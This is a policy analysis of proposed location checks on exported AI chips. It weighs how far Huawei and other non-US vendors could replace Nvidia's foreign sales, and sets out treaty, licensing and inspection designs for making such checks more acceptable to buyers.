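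The offer also included surveillance software from the Chinese company iFlytek that could recognise vehicles and people and connect to a national population database. Buying this software from a Chinese supplier would be an odd choice for a government whose main worry was foreign access to its systems, although a government might want surveillance tools for its own use and still object to foreigners tracking its chips.

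The US State Department responded by organising a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, as Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. After Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre using Nvidia technology, according to Lee's (2026) *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. If half of that money bought chips at $30,000 each, Egypt would get about 17,000, with roughly 40 times the computing power of Huawei's offer, before counting other costs. Egypt could still buy Huawei's much smaller system for government work. This suggests that American diplomacy and a larger supply of chips can win over a buyer that already has a Chinese offer.

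The other efforts are at earlier stages. Huawei planned its first AI chip launch in South Korea for the end of 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026). In Latin America it was considering using Ascend chips in its own cloud rather than selling them. The head of its cloud business there told Patrick that the 950 series was "still in the early stages" of use even in China.

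The overseas cloud service may become the easiest way for foreign buyers to try Ascend, because they can rent a few chips without building anything. Huawei opened it on 30 November, coincidentally the day Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds. Huawei had set the timetable in September, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). If the service attracts customers who mention Nvidia's tracking, that would be the first direct evidence of the substitution the trade groups predict.

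### Why China is a separate case

Huawei already outsells Nvidia in China by a wide margin, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Nvidia sold about $10 million of Hopper data-centre chips there in the quarter to January 2026, or roughly 330 chips at $30,000 each. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, presumably most to Chinese customers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* suggest that Chinese-designed chips will soon supply nearly the whole market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's pursuit of self-reliance.

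Chinese companies had still been able to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. BIS issued an export rule in November 2026 to stop this in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, according to Tanner's *US tightens AI chip exports to data centres in SEA and Brazil*. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters need a licence for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

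The effects appeared within weeks. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, four people familiar with the plans told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, and would move most of that budget if it lost access altogether. None of the companies has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule.

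Huawei will get only some of this money. It should remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, but Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself. Chinese factories can't meet the extra demand, so some of the spending may not happen. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule sets everyone in China back.

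A tracking duty would add little to these losses. Nvidia forecasts no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips in China, so a location check would put almost no legal sales there at risk. The Chinese cloud companies are leaving because the US is cutting off their access, and would have to leave even if the chips had no governance features.

Smuggling is an exception, because a working check would reduce the number of chips smuggled into China. Nvidia would lose some sales, and Chinese buyers who had relied on smugglers would want more domestic chips. Huawei would then have even fewer to spare for other countries, so a requirement that pushed some foreign buyers towards Huawei could also make it harder for Huawei to supply them.

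The November rule may spread Ascend chips in Southeast Asia more than a location check would. A Malaysian neocloud that can no longer rent Nvidia chips to its Chinese customers could install Ascend chips for them instead, and those customers might already have converted their software to run on Ascend.

### Other makers outside the United States

Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is the next largest possible source, and ByteDance is already among its main customers. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon hoped to make about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times as many as the year before. But only about a fifth of its most advanced dies were usable. Cambricon and Huawei both rely on SMIC, so part of any increase in Cambricon's output may be offset by a decrease in Huawei's.

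Chinese designers' limited access to foreign factories is also shrinking. In November, according to AsiaOne, TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and generally steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC began mass production on those processes more than 15 years ago, and they are unsuitable for competitive AI accelerators.

South Korean designers can use Samsung and TSMC, and have easier access to HBM. Rebellions has announced a chip with about the same 8-bit speed and memory as an H200. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced chips in January 2026. Each has about a quarter of an H100's computing power, so the whole batch had less than 450 B300s. These companies could satisfy a few buyers who want to run models on non-American chips, but they could not supply a large neocloud in 2027.

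European companies offer even fewer alternatives to US chips. SiPearl, a French company with EU backing, has concentrated on general-purpose processors for supercomputers. The Dutch company Axelera sells AI chips mainly for cameras, robots and small servers. In 2025 the EU awarded Axelera up to €61.6 million to develop a data-centre chip, about a tenth of what designing a leading AI chip can cost.

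The Chip Security Act would still not cover these makers, and buying their chips would not carry the legal risk of buying Huawei's Ascend chips. If one of them began producing in volume, many governments would find it a more attractive alternative than Huawei. It would first have to secure manufacturing capacity and memory, competing with Nvidia and Google for both.

### How much of Nvidia's foreign business Huawei could replace in 2027

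The following calculation gives a rough upper limit. It measures sales in computing power, assuming that a buyer leaving Nvidia wants the same amount from Huawei.

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of 11.8 million. Its revenue doubled over the following year. If its shipments also doubled and then stopped growing, it would ship about 23.7 million in 2027. About 18% of the world's AI computing power has gone to countries other than the US and China. If the same share of Nvidia's 2027 shipments went to those countries, they would receive about 4.3 million.

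The low estimate of Huawei's output is 528,000 H100-equivalents a year, assuming it keeps shipping 132,000 a quarter. The high estimate is 1.6 million in 2027. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 packages in 2026, as many as 1.6 million dies could fill, then doubles that number in 2027, and that every chip is as fast as a 960DT.

**Huawei's exports.** Exporting everything is only a theoretical upper limit, because it would leave Huawei's Chinese customers with nothing. Even one-fifth is a generous assumption. Under the low estimate, that share would still be more than five times the Egyptian bid and the largest possible Malaysian order combined.

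| | Low output | High output |
|---|---|---|
| **Huawei's total output (H100-equivalents)** | 528,000 | 1,600,000 |
| **Share of Nvidia's non-Chinese foreign sales replaced if Huawei exports one-fifth** | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| **Share replaced if Huawei exports everything** | 12% | 38% |
| **Loss as a share of all Nvidia's sales, one-fifth exported** | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| **Loss as a share of all Nvidia's sales, everything exported** | 2.2% | 6.8% |

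Even if all the output in the high estimate were exported, which is impossible, Nvidia would lose 6.8% of its sales, about half the 14% break-even point in the worked example.

The biggest uncertainty is Huawei's output, since a breakthrough in Chinese memory production could push it above the high estimate. The 18% is also an average for all makers' chips since 2022, and Nvidia's own share may differ. Some of those chips are in foreign data centres owned by companies such as Microsoft, which are unlikely to buy from Huawei. Huawei could therefore realistically compete for fewer than 4.3 million sales, but it could take a larger share of them, particularly in a country such as Malaysia. That larger share would not raise Nvidia's total loss, because Huawei would have the same number of chips to sell.

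Nvidia could also lose sales that no competitor gains. A government that distrusted American chips and couldn't get Chinese ones might postpone its data centre or build a smaller one. Huawei's production capacity doesn't limit these losses, although Nvidia could sell the unwanted chips elsewhere while demand exceeds supply.

Huawei would have some time to increase production. The Act's first checks would not be due until the end of 2027, so any sales lost because of them would mostly be lost in 2028 and later. But to take 14% of Nvidia's sales at the 2027 rate, Huawei would have to export about 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, twice the high estimate of its entire output.

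## How a rule could be written to lose fewer buyers

Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to take a damaging share of Nvidia's sales, but its output is growing, and a rule that takes effect at the end of 2027 could last for many years. To limit how many buyers switch to vendors the rule doesn't cover, Congress and the Commerce Department could try to bring more of the world's vendors under the same duty, or they could design the check so that fewer buyers object to it.

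### Extending US rules to chips made abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign chip can be covered if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as a chip-design program. It can also be covered if an essential piece of factory equipment, such as a testing machine, is the direct product of American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so almost any AI chip could meet the second condition.

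Whether the rule applies also depends on the chip's destination. In November 2024, it covered advanced chips going to certain groups of countries or to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies took delivery. It therefore covered a South Korean AI chip going to an Emirati company but not the same chip going to a Malaysian company.

A chip subject to US export rules may need a US licence, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to that licence. Commerce could extend the licence requirement to more destinations and license South Korean chips only if they carried a location check. Rebellions and FuriosaAI would probably comply, because they depend on Samsung and TSMC, whose factories need American equipment. The Chip Security Act's requirements don't cover foreign chips, so Commerce would have to write a separate rule. Allied governments might also resent it. When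 US satellite rules applied to European satellites with American parts, Alcatel designed satellites without them, although replacing the American equipment in a chip factory would be far harder.

The same rule cannot make Huawei build in a feature. According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), an advanced Chinese-designed chip probably needed a US licence when the designer sent its files to the factory, when the factory delivered the finished chip, and whenever certain blacklisted companies took part. These rules forbid unlicensed transactions but do not specify what a chip must contain.

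Commerce could offer Huawei a licence if its chips carry a check. Huawei already makes Ascend chips without a licence, but the offer would still have some value because its foreign customers would no longer risk American penalties. That risk is one of the main reasons to avoid Ascend, though, so removing it might lose American vendors more buyers than the check on Huawei's chips would save.

The rule does more to limit how many chips Huawei can sell. In December 2024 BIS added foreign direct product rules meant to impair the production of advanced chips in countries of concern. Buyers may then have to wait for an unchecked chip, but the rules won't add checks to the chips they eventually receive.

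### Matching laws in other countries

Allied governments could pass their own laws instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. They would then audit sellers at random and require hardware features, possibly including location verification. Eventually they would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement.

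The agreement would need few founding members, because the most advanced parts of the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in that chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Matching laws in allied countries would save American vendors few sales at first, because vendors there make few AI chips. The laws would matter more if a South Korean company began producing in volume. They might also make the check look less like an American tool, because a Malaysian neocloud would face the same requirement whether it bought from an American or a South Korean vendor.

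Each ally would still be tempted to exempt its own vendors so they could sell to customers who distrust the other allies' chips. Belfield expects members to punish this free-riding by withholding chips from any country that sets itself up as a "compute haven". That threat should work on a country that imports its chips. It would be weaker against South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that American vendors need.

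Importing countries could impose a rule on Huawei that exporting countries cannot. Under Belfield's proposal, member countries would have to track advanced chips on their own territory. If Malaysia required a location check on every AI chip in its data centres, Huawei would have to provide one or give up its Malaysian sales, just as every phone maker had to include an anti-theft lock to sell in California. Malaysia would probably want easier access to Nvidia chips in return. Several neighbouring countries would need the same law, or a data-centre company that disliked it could build in Indonesia instead.

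### The same problem between the United States and China

The most direct way to cover Huawei would be for the United States and China to agree that each will bind its own vendors. But the two countries would then face the same problem as the two vendors in the earlier example.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each country gains 5 a year from knowing where the other's chips are and loses 3 from revealing where its own are. If only one country's chips carry a check, sales worth 2 move to the other country's vendors.

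| | China's chips unchecked | China's chips checked |
|---|---|---|
| **US chips unchecked** | US 0, China 0 | US +7, China −5 |
| **US chips checked** | US −5, China +7 | US +2, China +2 |

Both countries are better off if both have their chips checked than if neither does, but each is better off leaving its own chips unchecked whatever the other does. Barnett (2026) describes a similar problem with limits on AI development in *The Closing Window*: a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires each side to verify what the other is doing.

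No authority can compel the United States and China the way Congress can compel Nvidia and AMD, so an agreement between the two countries would have to leave a cheater worse off. In the example, a country that secretly dropped its checks would gain an extra 5 a year until the other found out. If the agreement then collapsed, the cheater would lose 2 for every year the agreement would otherwise have continued. A cheater caught after one year would come out behind only if the agreement would have lasted more than two and a half years longer. Faster detection would make cheating less attractive by reducing what the cheater gains before being caught.

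Signals from chips could not provide that detection alone. Huawei could keep a copy of each Ascend chip's secret key, and Beijing could order the company to use those copies to answer challenges from another computer. China would have the same worry about Nvidia. When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers this kind of tampering during design or manufacture a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because it can affect a whole production run. The two countries would therefore also need inspections. Barnett cites the precedent of the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

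### What could bring China in

An agreement limited to exported chips would offer China very little, although the table shows the countries as equals. A working check on American exports would cut off smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's AI computing power. Huawei would also lose the chance to advertise its chips as untracked, though this matters little while it exports so few. In return, China would learn where chips are in places such as Malaysia, which it probably has little need to know.

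The US could offer China legal access to better chips. Belfield points out that the 2024 controls cut China off, whereas a Secure Chips Agreement would let it regain access by proving it was meeting safety requirements. Chinese companies would welcome this more than their government would, since it has discouraged purchases of the Nvidia chips that the US does allow. Beijing might prefer high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment, but either would help Huawei make more chips, and if the agreement later collapsed, Huawei would have more unchecked chips to sell.

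China would gain more from an agreement that also covered chips inside the United States, where most AI computing power is. That would be a far larger commitment than the Chip Security Act, which exempts those chips. Some of them may also be in military data centres that neither country wants to open to inspectors. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today, but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

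The talks in autumn 2026 did not get that far. After Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official descriptions of the dialogue quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention chips or ways to check them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

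Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. A consultant at the summit told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance. The two governments now have a forum where they could raise chip checks, but they have announced no plan to do so.

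### Designs that ask buyers for less trust

Commerce could make a check less worrying without waiting for another government. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which Commerce could combine.

| Design | What the buyer still has to trust | Protection against diversion lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports limited to country** | The server's operator to discard finer detail | Little, except near China's border |
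| **Software open to inspection** | The hardware, and whoever approves updates | Very little |
| **No disabling function** | The vendor not to add one later | Smuggled chips keep working |
| **Checks by an outside body** | That body, and still the chip's maker | Little if it reports quickly |
| **On-site inspection, no signals** | The inspectors | Warning of losses between visits |

A rule could limit location reports to the country a chip is in. A landmark server could record only whether a chip replied within a set time, then discard the exact delay. The operator could also combine the results, reporting for example that every chip licensed for Malaysia had replied in time, and identify individual chips only when they failed.

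Reporting only a chip's country works well in Kuala Lumpur, where a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China. It is harder in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, where a reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds. A country-level report would also miss chips moved from an approved data centre to a warehouse in the same country, which could be an early sign of smuggling. And the buyer would gain little privacy if Commerce still kept a record of each chip's location and user, as the June 2026 text allows.

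If a vendor published the code for the check, a buyer could hire experts to confirm that the code did nothing else. Remote attestation could then show the buyer that the chip was running the published version. Ansari describes a design that goes further by using an open-source security processor, whose logic outsiders could inspect.

Publishing the code should do little to weaken security, because the check depends on a secret key, not on secret code. Attackers could study the code for mistakes, but so could independent researchers. Buyers would still have to trust that the physical chip matched its published design. A vendor could also send a harmful update, so buyers would need the right to examine each update before installing it.

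To avoid deterring buyers, Congress could clearly ban functions that disable chips. The Act's current clause does not clearly ban them. Gomes cites a warning from the researcher Lennart Heim that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Ansari considers the main objection to such a switch political, because whoever controlled it would have power over other countries' computing.

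Leaving out the off-switch gives up the most protection of any change in the table. A location check can show that a chip has disappeared, but the chip will still work in China. Similarly, Apple let owners locate missing iPhones before 2013, but robberies fell after it added a lock that made stolen phones useless.

Barnett would keep this protection. He suggests that governments could require chips to work only if they prove their location, because owners could otherwise turn the check off. But a check can be compulsory without disabling the chip. If a chip didn't reply, Commerce could order an inspection, and refuse the owner further chips if the owner did not cooperate.

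Gomes proposes a compromise in which several governments would have to approve any use of an off-switch, much as some nuclear weapons require authorisation from more than one person. If every government has to sign an order to disable a chip, each can protect its own buyers by refusing. But a licence that every government must regularly renew would let any one of them disable the chip by refusing to sign. Ansari classifies this kind of shared control as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a government fails to respond.

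An independent organisation could run the landmark servers and tell BIS only which chips had failed the check. Gomes suggests regional authorities under bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, within a system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A Malaysian buyer might trust a regional body more than Nvidia or BIS, but Nvidia would still make the chip and write its firmware.

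An outside body would weaken the check if its members could delay reporting problems. Gomes's proposed process starts with a chance to correct the problem and ends by referring the case to an international enforcement body, which would give smugglers plenty of time to disappear. Automatic reports to BIS would avoid this delay but make the body look less independent. A new international agency is unlikely to be ready by the end of 2027, so a private auditor would be more realistic for the first checks.

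Some buyers may reject any chip that sends signals to an outside server. The rule could let inspectors check their chips in person instead, using a laptop to make each one sign a challenge without connecting the data centre to an outside network.

Inspectors would not have to test every chip. If 10% of a large site's chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 50 chosen at random from the export records would have a 99.5% chance of discovering it:

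1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

If only 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to check a random sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A larger weakness is that, with one visit a year, chips that disappeared at a random moment would go unnoticed for six months on average. Inspections also reveal more about a buyer than signals exchanged with a landmark server, so a secretive buyer might prefer the signals.

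Commerce could let each buyer choose between signals and inspections, whichever American vendor it bought from. This would avoid pushing suspicious buyers from Nvidia to AMD. In the worked example, each vendor earns 99 if all its suspicious buyers go abroad. If the option of inspection kept half of them, each vendor would earn 104, more than the 100 it earns with no rule. Smugglers would probably choose inspections too, so the visits would have to be frequent and unannounced, and buyers would need to pay some of the cost.

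### Chips and vendors that stay outside

Even a well-designed standard would leave out most chips that vendors had already sold. Gomes accepts this but argues that a rule can work by covering new production. He compares this approach to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over several years.

A rule's coverage grows faster when exports grow faster. If exports of AI computing power double every year, each year's exports roughly equal those of all earlier years combined. A rule that began at the end of 2027 would then cover about half of all exported computing power by the end of 2028 and three-quarters by the end of 2029. If exports stayed at their 2027 level, it would cover only a third and then half. Firmware updates could bring some older chips under the rule, but smugglers would not install the updates.

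The remaining chips matter less as substitutes for new chips than for their effect on an agreement with China. A company planning a large new data centre in 2029 is unlikely to fill it with used chips from 2027 or earlier just to avoid a check, since newer ones would probably be much faster. But Barnett warns that even a small share of untracked chips can undermine limits on AI development if their absolute number is large enough. He estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, fewer than smugglers have probably already moved into China.

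Buyers switching to vendors outside the agreement are a bigger problem, because those vendors can increase their sales. Nvidia and AMD have a reason to support the single international standard that Gomes favours, since they sell nearly everywhere. Huawei would have the same reason only if the countries it wanted to sell to required the check. Malaysia, Huawei's most advanced known prospect for exporting Ascend chips, has announced no such requirement.
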